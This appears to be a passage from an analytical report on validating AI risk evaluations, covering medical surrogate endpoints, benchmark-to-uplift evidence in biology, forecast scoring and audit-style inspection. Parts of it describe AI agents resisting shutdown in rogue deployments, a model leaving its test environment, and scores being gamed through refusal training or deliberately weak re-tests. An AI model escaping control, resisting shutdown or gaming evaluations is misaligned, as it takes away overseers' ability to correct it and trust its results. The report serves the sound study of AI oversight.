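Condition 1 means that patients with the same surrogate history face the same death rate whichever treatment they take, so the treatment can affect survival only through changes that the surrogate captures. Condition 2 means that the surrogate predicts death. Prentice also excludes the unusual case in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

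A correlation between surrogate and outcome satisfies only condition 2. In an invented example, 40% of untreated heart patients have frequent extra heartbeats. Within a year, 10% of these patients die, compared with 2% of the others. A drug cuts the share with extra beats to 10%:

| | Share with extra beats | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 10% | 2% | 5.2% |
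| Drug that acts only on the extra beats | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Drug that also adds 5 points to everyone's risk | 10% | 15% | 7% | 7.8% |

The toxic drug suppresses extra beats as well as the safe one but raises deaths by half, even though patients with extra beats still die more often than those without them.

A surrogate may also work for some treatments but not others. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many surrogates would meet the conditions, and cited a large trial in which healthier blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol did not bring the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

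Researchers often check condition 1 by adjusting for the surrogate and seeing whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists this among the usual tests. A small trial can pass this test because it has too little data to detect any remaining effect.

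### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can leave a patient with extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes if untreated. Suppressing the extra beats with drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and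 26 on placebo (3.5%) had died. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 2.5-fold increase in the risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

If condition 1 had held, and fewer extra beats meant less danger, the drugs would have reduced deaths. So patients on the drugs must have died more often than patients on placebo with the same number of extra beats. A reviewer who had approved the drugs because they suppressed extra beats would have been right about the surrogate every time.

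### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs the surrogate is often tumour shrinkage or the time before the disease gets worse. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

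*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed up 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30, while the effect of the other 33 on survival was still unknown. The surrogate had correctly predicted longer survival for 47% of the 57 uses with known results.

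A drug can help without prolonging life, for instance by reducing pain, but counting quality of life as well makes little difference to the results. The ASCO Post describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which 43% of the drugs showed a benefit in survival or quality of life within five years of accelerated approval.

The FDA converted 51 of the 90 approvals into regular ones, but only 25 of these had evidence of longer survival. The other 26 were again based on surrogates. AI evaluators do much the same when they check one benchmark against another.

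Accelerated approval may still be worthwhile. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older American patients about 76,000 extra years of life, though three approvals accounted for 68% of them. The figures also cover only drugs that did well on a surrogate, so they leave out any useful drugs that did badly on one and never reached patients.

### From benchmark score to harm

Evaluators use a model's score on a biology benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks, to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. This judgment relies on two assumptions. The first is that a model with a high score gives people substantial help with laboratory work, which researchers call uplift and can measure in a controlled trial. The second is that models that give more uplift lead to more harm in the world.

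For the first step, Prentice's condition 1 would require that any two models with the same score give people the same amount of help. Training can easily break this link. A developer might train a model on questions like those in the benchmark, which raises the score but may not make the model more useful in a laboratory. Or the developer might train it to refuse questions phrased like the benchmark's, which lowers the score but leaves the model just as helpful to someone who rephrases them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) observes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks systematically.

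### The 2025 laboratory trial

The trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues is the best public test of the first step. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in the trial, 5.2% of novices who could use o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

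Most people who had seen the benchmark scores expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without.

The help AI gave with questions on a computer seems not to have carried over to laboratory work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices answered biology questions on a computer, and those with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. That study had just 57 participants, and the experts had at most half an hour for each question.

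Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much the models help novices, because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the one task where they could compare model use with success, participants who used the models more did not succeed more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

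The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 went on to succeed, so most failures looked like a lack of manual skill. According to the notebooks, only 29 had started their last attempt with a workable plan. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

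This makes the trial a poor guide to newer models. If wrong advice caused much of the difficulty, better models could remove it, and the same high benchmark score might go with much more uplift in 2026 than in 2025.

The result shows that in mid-2025 a very high score did not guarantee a large benefit to novices. Scores may still be informative about uplift, since the trial compared AI with no AI and so did not test whether higher-scoring models help more than lower-scoring ones. It also did not test how much the models would help trained biologists.

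The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped somewhat. But progress through the steps is itself a surrogate for finishing, and in one task the AI group led at every step except the last.

A trial like this could also be used to check an evaluator's verdict within a year or so, but with 153 participants it can refute only extreme verdicts. An evaluator who had said that the models would triple novices' success would look wrong, but the result is consistent with both a doubling and no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

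### Validation needs outcomes

Researchers can validate a surrogate only if they have data on both the surrogate and the outcome. For cancer drugs, they can check how closely effects on the surrogate correlate with effects on survival across many trials. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this approach, called trial-level surrogacy, to tests of language models.

Data on the first step, from score to uplift, are expensive but obtainable. METR (2026) has published a proposal by one of the laboratory trial's authors to run such trials about twice a year and use them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9m, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, but it occupied four people for over a year. Adding another model costs little once the participants are there, so trials could include some weaker models to test whether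 uplift rises with the score. The proposal assumes that a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards when the results arrive, which is not true of open-weight models.

There is no outcome data for the second step, from uplift to catastrophe. Evaluators need a surrogate because catastrophes are so rare, and the same rarity prevents anyone from validating it. Parry and colleagues had to ask for opinions instead. Their respondents' median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. If a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. So the respondents think uplift matters, but the middle half of their original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. As with other small risks, a few years without such an outbreak would do little to narrow that range.

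### Ways round the missing outcomes

Evaluators could validate surrogates on lesser harms, which happen often enough to count. For example, they could check whether models with higher scores on hacking tests are used more often in ordinary computer break-ins. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that existing public benchmarks could already support claims about frequent kinds of harm, but also that a surrogate must predict the serious outcome in the population concerned. Using common harms to validate a surrogate for rare ones assumes that the relationship is the same for both. A thief who robs small businesses may need only a working program, while an attack on a power grid may take a team months to plan, so a hacking score could predict the first much better than the second. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for making a similar assumption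 when they extended the arrhythmia trial's warning to heart conditions that the trial had not studied.

Another approach is to validate each link separately and then combine the results. One trial could measure help with planning, and another could measure help with laboratory work. This assumes that the trials cover every route by which AI affects the outcome. The laboratory trial gave its participants equipment and materials, so it could not measure help with getting them. It also fixed the number of participants. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and tripled the number of people who tried, successes would rise 4.2-fold, but such a trial would measure only the 1.4-fold increase.

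A more modest use of surrogates does not require predicting how much harm follows from a given score. If causing the harm requires a certain ability, and a model's score shows that it cannot supply that ability, the evaluator can rule out one kind of help without outcome data. Developers used biology benchmarks this way while models did worse than experts on them. The inference assumes that the ability is necessary and that better elicitation would not raise the score. It also works only while scores are low, and according to METR, models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks. Models may score low again on some harder tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that earlier benchmarks may have left out. A low score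 on these tasks would be reassuring only about misuse that depends on reading such data well.

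## Scoring evaluators on forecasts that resolve

An evaluator who understands a model should be able to predict results that can be checked, even if nobody ever learns whether the verdict "this model is safe" was right. For example, the evaluator could estimate the chance that someone will get the model past 50% on a set of hacking tasks by next December, or that the model's biology score will be ten points higher on a re-test. A regulator could require a dozen such forecasts with every verdict, wait for the results and publish each evaluator's forecasting score.

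Every question has a date and an agreed way of settling it, so a bad forecast will almost certainly come to light, however low *r* is for the verdict itself. The scores are useful only if evaluators who forecast well also give better verdicts.

### The Brier score

Because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong, researchers average a score over many forecasts, most often the Brier score:

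(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Two invented evaluators might do as follows on three questions about one model:

| Question | A's forecast | B's forecast | Answer | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it pass 50% on the hacking tasks within a year? | 70% | 95% | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
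| Will a re-test raise its biology score by ten points? | 20% | 2% | No | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| Will the developer report that it left a test environment? | 40% | 5% | Yes | 0.3600 | 0.9025 |
| Average | | | | 0.163 | 0.302 |

B was closer on two of the three questions, but one confident mistake made its overall score worse than the other evaluator's, and worse than that of someone who always says 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge the evaluators by. If the model had stayed in its test environment, B would have won with a score of 0.002 against 0.097.

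The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose an evaluator believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The score it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The evaluator's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. Under the general definition in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), a scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. Some natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *y*, an evaluator who believed the probability of danger was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting zero.

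A proper rule also rewards investigation. Suppose an evaluator's fee falls by $1m times its Brier score. If it knows nothing about a question and says 50%, it loses $250,000. If some work lets it say either 90% or 10%, and it is right about those chances, it loses $90,000 on average. The evaluator therefore gains from doing the work if it costs less than $160,000.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* included professional forecasters' predictions of when AI models would reach certain results on the company's tests. It was an early attempt to include forecasts tied to dates in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

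A year later, researchers from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS used a statistical method instead. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, first extrapolated the ratings that users give chatbots in side-by-side comparisons. They then estimated what benchmark scores would go with those ratings in January 2026. Around the same time, 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, answered a survey about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports what happened:

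| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The 0.73 for RE-Bench assumed only basic elicitation, so it was bound to be low. Otherwise the two methods made similar errors. They slightly overestimated progress in software and badly underestimated it in hacking, the skill in the table that most concerns an evaluator of dangers. Some survey respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Many were also overconfident about hacking, where only 70% of the respondents' 80% confidence ranges contained the answer, compared with 87% on SWE-Bench Verified.

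Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. On the 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than either assuming that nothing would change or assuming that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was more accurate than its typical member's.

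In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

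The experts' median estimate was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that score. AI had already reached it, so by their own reasoning the risk was about five times their main estimate. Yet when Parry and colleagues later put a similar question to a different group, after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%. The groups and the wording differed, but experts evidently do not raise their estimates just because a condition they once said would increase the risk has been met.

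The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to continue through 2028. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

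In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task, measured by the time it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time could manage 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Evaluators can also underestimate progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR employee describes forecasts for 2026, made in mid-January, that already seemed much too conservative a month later.

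But a list of settled forecasts can exaggerate how much people underestimate AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A solution would settle the question as "yes" at once, but nothing can settle it as "no" before 2040, so anyone who scores only settled questions will count cases of unexpectedly fast progress before cases of slow progress. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had resolved early in this way. The year-end scores in the table avoid the problem because all the questions closed on the same date.

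### When the true chance is 1%

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one evaluator says 1% while another says 0.1%. By the formula above, the second evaluator's score is worse than the first's by an average of (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081 points, per question. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,417 questions that can detect differences of 0.004, about fifty times as large. The comparison is rough, because scores on rare events also vary less.

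The event happens on about one question in a hundred, and the evaluator who said 0.1% scores better on the other ninety-nine. There is a 37% chance that the event never happens in 100 independent questions, which would leave that evaluator ahead despite understating the danger tenfold. Even after 1,000 questions, that evaluator has a 7% chance of being ahead.

The financial incentive is just as weak. If the fee falls by $1m times the Brier score, an evaluator who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% loses an average of $81. A developer's repeat business is worth far more. To make the understatement cost $100,000 on average, the fee would have to fall by $1.2bn times the score, and the evaluator would owe nearly all of that if the event happened.

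The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. When the event happens, the evaluator who said 0.1% loses 6.9 points and the one who said 1% loses 4.6. Under this rule, the chance that the wrong evaluator is ahead after 1,000 questions falls from 7% to 1%. But no evaluator will have 1,000 independent chances of catastrophe to forecast, and an evaluator who says 0% incurs an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

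Adding questions about common events to enlarge the question set can hide a forecaster's skill at predicting rare ones. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin-tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-tosses scores 0.125. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster looks worse than one who knows only the base rate of the rare events but does a little better than chance on the coin-tosses, and scores about 0.1. Mistakes in recording the answers also matter more for rare events. If the people resolving the questions record one non-event in a hundred as an event, something with a 1% chance will seem to happen about 2% of the time.

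Even when evaluators forecast whether a re-test will overturn a clearance, they can be forecasting a rare event. In the earlier example, 2 of 83 cleared models were dangerous. If re-tests find half of such mistakes, they will overturn only about 1.2% of clearances. Asking the evaluator to forecast the model's re-test score is therefore better, since every re-test produces a score.

Precursor events help for the same reason. The evaluator in the earlier example put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in 100, so it would expect one precursor every ten years when the true rate was one a year. Its forecast for at least one precursor in the coming year would be about 10%, against a true chance of 63%. That mistake adds 0.29 to its Brier score on average, more than 3,500 times as much as the same mistake about the catastrophe itself. As before, this works only if people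 know how often precursors lead to catastrophe.

It would be even worse to wait for a disaster and then check who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with one who always predicted a value far too high. Over all cases, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. But in the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the second had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Judging evaluators only on disasters would thus favour those who always predict one. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists did not win their appeal until 2015.

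### Does skill on common questions carry over to rare ones?

If evaluators' forecasts of catastrophe can't be scored, their record of forecasting common events has to stand in for their skill at forecasting rare ones, and there is little evidence that it is a good proxy.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This does not prove that accurate forecasters are poor judges of catastrophic risk, because nobody yet knows which estimates are right. But a regulator who picked the most accurate forecasters would still not have known which risk estimate to believe.

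The survey about the 2025 laboratory trial had a similar result. The 15 respondents who best predicted the trial's results gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Those 15 differed much more among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

The same survey shows how a fixed outlook can be mistaken for skill. Superforecasters expected 16% of the novices with AI to succeed and virologists expected 40%, but 5.2% did. In the 2022 tournament, however, superforecasters had given lower probabilities than the experts to the AI progress that followed. Someone who always expects less of AI than others do would look good in the laboratory survey and bad in the tournament, regardless of skill. An evaluator's record should therefore include questions on which optimists and pessimists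 about AI would each sometimes be right.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, comes closest to testing skill at forecasting uncommon events over long periods. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked specialists and other forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which borders would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the weapons questions, against 0.057 for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on the border questions, averaging 0.097 against 0.092.

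So expertise can help with forecasts decades ahead, but here it helped on only one of the two subjects. The study included only 15 proliferation specialists, and the events were not very rare, since 12% of the weapons questions and 23% of the border questions resolved "yes" over 25 years. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study could not have distinguished someone who believed the chance was 1% from someone who believed it was 0.1%.

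There is some evidence that good forecasters can make finer distinctions. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes researchers Barbara Mellers and Jeffrey Friedman on a study of geopolitical forecasts, in which forecasts were more accurate when people used numbers instead of words or a few broad categories. The gain was especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. This suggests that some skill extends to rare events, though atrocities are common enough for researchers to score forecasts of them.

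### Easy questions and influence over the answers

An evaluator that chose its own questions could fill its record with easy ones, such as whether a small chatbot will design a working reactor within a week. An outside body should therefore set the same questions for everyone and compare the scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming no change. One measure of skill is 1 minus the evaluator's score divided by the rule's score. If both score 0.01 on easy questions, the evaluator's skill is zero. If the evaluator scores 0.15 on hard questions and the rule scores 0.25, its skill is 40%. The 2022 tournament suggests that many evaluators would struggle to achieve a skill above zero.

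The body should also not give the top-ranked evaluator a prize. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of coming first. If many questions depend on whether the next generation of models is a breakthrough, an evaluator can stake all those forecasts on one outcome and either win easily or fail badly. Paying evaluators by score, over several separate years, makes this gamble unattractive.

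Developers and evaluators can influence some of the outcomes being forecast. The survey of 421 people asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. To answer such questions, forecasters have to predict both the company's decisions and its models' capabilities. Similarly, an evaluator that forecasts "no improvement" and runs its own re-test could make the forecast come true by not trying very hard, so different people should make the forecast and run the test.

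A good warning can also prevent the event it predicts, and the Brier score then penalizes the evaluator who gave it. An evaluator who forecast a 40% chance of a major break-in would lose 0.16 points if the developer acted on the warning and prevented it. A question about what a stored copy of the model can do with its safeguards off avoids this problem, because the warning doesn't change the copy.

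### Turning METR's warning into a forecast

Evaluators often write predictions that nobody can score. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR said it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months", meaning that agents running without permission would become much harder to shut down. The sentence includes no amount, date or probability.

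Researchers can fix one of these faults afterwards. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a way to infer a numerical probability from a forecast's wording, and applies it to fourteen documents on political subjects. But readers might agree that "we expect" means about 80% and still have no way to decide whether a given increase was "substantial".

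METR has published more precise forecasts. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then extrapolated past growth in many resampled versions of its data. The 97.5th percentile gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. But the forecast excludes breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power, so METR could attribute a higher result to one of those.

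The forecast also left open how to count cheating, a choice that changed METR's later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold.

METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026, which suggests a way to settle a sharper version of its warning. With invented figures, it might read:

- **Event:** In an exercise on an isolated copy of one company's systems, agents instructed to keep running are still running 72 hours after security staff start trying to shut them down.
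- **Deadline:** 31 December 2026.
- **Probability:** 70%.
- **Who decides:** a panel with no members from METR or the company.
- **If no exercise takes place:** the question is void, and METR publishes the reason.

Under these terms, OpenAI's agents in July would not have counted, because they ran for days before anyone knew they needed to be stopped. METR could ask the same question for 24 hours and for two weeks as well, with probabilities of 85% and 40%. If the agents lasted four days, the three forecasts would score 0.0225, 0.09 and 0.16. The three thresholds would also show what METR meant by "substantially".

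People can read even a precisely worded question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the expert panel because it had presented answers to one question as plain probabilities, when the question had asked people to predict what others would later conclude. The correction appears in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. Before collecting forecasts, the body that sets the questions could ask a few outsiders how each question should resolve under several imagined outcomes, and rewrite any question on which the outsiders disagree.

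## Holding evaluators accountable for how they worked

Forecasts test whether an evaluator can predict measurable results, but they do not show how carefully it examined a particular model. An inspector can check this by reading the evaluator's files, without waiting for a disaster, a re-test or a deadline. Psychologists use the term "process accountability" for judging people by how they worked, rather than by whether they turned out to be right ("outcome accountability").

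### When to inspect the work instead of the result

The management scholar William Ouchi argued in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) that the best way to supervise people depends on whether the supervisor can measure what they produce and whether anyone knows how the work should be done. He gave an example of each combination:

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
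|---|---|---|
| **Method well understood** | Check either one (the Apollo moon programme) | Check the work (a tin-can factory) |
| **Method poorly understood** | Check the results (a women's boutique) | Rely on shared values, ritual and ceremony (a research laboratory) |

Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Employers should pay for behaviour when results are uncertain or hard to measure, when they can observe what workers do, and when the task is "programmable", meaning someone can specify the right steps in advance.

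The results of AI evaluations are hard to measure, which is a reason to check how the evaluators worked. But only part of that work follows steps that can be specified in advance. Running a hacking exercise fifty times and counting the successes is routine, while inventing a new way to elicit a hidden ability is closer to laboratory research. An inspector can easily tell whether an evaluator skipped the routine work, but not whether it missed a good idea.

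Inspectors also make mistakes. In the earlier example, an evaluator with $5m to lose would do $1m of extra checking if a perfectly reliable inspector examined slightly more than one job in five. Now let *s* be the share of jobs inspected, *d* the chance that the inspector notices skipped work, *a* the chance that the inspector wrongly faults careful work, and *P* the penalty. The checking pays for itself if

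*s* × (*d* − *a*) × *P* > *c*

With *d* at 80% and *a* at 10%, the inspector has to examine 29% of jobs. With *d* at 50% and *a* at 30%, the evaluator only breaks even if the inspector examines every job. The condition doesn't depend on the revelation probability, *r*, so the incentive remains even if no missed danger ever comes to light. But it also doesn't depend on whether the required work finds dangers.

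### Experiments on process and outcome accountability

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to make probability judgments. Some expected to explain how they reached their judgments (process accountability), and others expected to be assessed on accuracy (outcome accountability). Process accountability improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things were true. Outcome accountability did not help and in some respects made judgments worse.

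Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience also needs to be well informed, want accuracy, care about how people reasoned and have a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to shift towards the audience's view if they know it, and to defend their own if they have already committed to it. An AI evaluator should therefore know from the start that someone may inspect its files, and that person should not work for the developer, whose preferred verdict is obvious.

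Most of these experiments were short, so participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues ran a much longer one, described in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest. Those who answered for accuracy also did better than those who answered for reasoning, and this lead grew over time. However, forecasters who answered for their reasoning gave explanations that were more useful to other people. Those who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for accuracy.

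The tournament's questions resolved while it was still running. Most safety verdicts are never confirmed or refuted, so evaluators cannot learn from them in the same way. Nor does the experiment show how process accountability performs over ten months without any answers. It does suggest that a regulator should score evaluators on whatever can be checked, such as forecasts of re-test results, and also inspect their work.

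### How the PCAOB inspects audits

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has inspected audit firms' work since the early 2000s. It makes annual visits to firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and visits smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because something about them looks risky, such as the company's industry or a complicated acquisition, and pick some at random. They concentrate on a few difficult areas of each audit, such as revenue, rather than repeating the whole audit. They read the audit team's working papers and question the team.

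The PCAOB mainly checks whether the auditor had enough evidence to support its opinion on the day it signed. If not, the PCAOB publishes the deficiency under the audit firm's name, without naming the client. It publishes criticisms of the firm's general quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year.

PCAOB staff reported that 39% of the audits inspected in 2024 had such a deficiency, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These rates overstate how common poor work is, because inspectors choose audits that are more likely to have problems. Still, only about 3% of companies a year announce that investors can no longer rely on their past accounts, so inspectors find unsupported opinions far more often than anyone finds seriously wrong accounts. Inspections therefore give a firm many more occasions to face consequences for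 careless work.

The PCAOB, though a model for AI oversight, is politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. The proposal failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The PCAOB's fines fell by half the same year. An inspector that depends on political support can lose its power even if its inspections are as good as before.

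### Do inspectors' findings agree with outcomes?

In *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019), Daniel Aobdia compared academic measures of audit quality with the PCAOB's confidential findings and audit firms' internal inspections. Audits with deficiencies were more likely to involve accounts that the company later restated, and more likely to involve companies that had barely reported a profit, a common sign of manipulated earnings. Many of the other academic measures did not match the inspection results.

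This is the best evidence that inspecting how auditors worked can indicate whether their conclusions were right. The inspectors are evidently assessing more than the neatness of the paperwork, but the evidence is not conclusive. An inspector's finding may itself lead a company to re-examine its accounts and restate them, and restatements reveal only the errors that someone found.

Auditors respond to inspection findings too. Aobdia found in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018) that after inspectors identified a deficiency in an audit, firms put more effort into that client's audit and into other audits by the same partner or office.

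Some auditors have also cheated. Former PCAOB employees told KPMG which of its audits the inspectors were going to examine, and KPMG staff revised the working papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. This improved the papers without improving the audits themselves. In 2019 the firm paid $50m to settle SEC charges that included this conduct. AI evaluators could also alter their electronic records, so a standard should require them to file a copy that can't be changed with an outside body on the day they give their verdict.

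### What a process standard for AI evaluators would require

The White House accord asks AI companies for an independent assessor but does not say how the assessor should work. A standard would have to start with access, since an evaluator cannot find what the developer does not let it examine. More access is not equally useful for every verdict, though. In Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a small neural network stands in for the auditor. The researchers varied how much of a model's workings it could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, then measured how well it did at three tasks:

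- **Estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people.** More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access.
- **Detecting a developer that reports the model's answer to a different question.** Access was decisive, and the layers nearest the model's input helped most.
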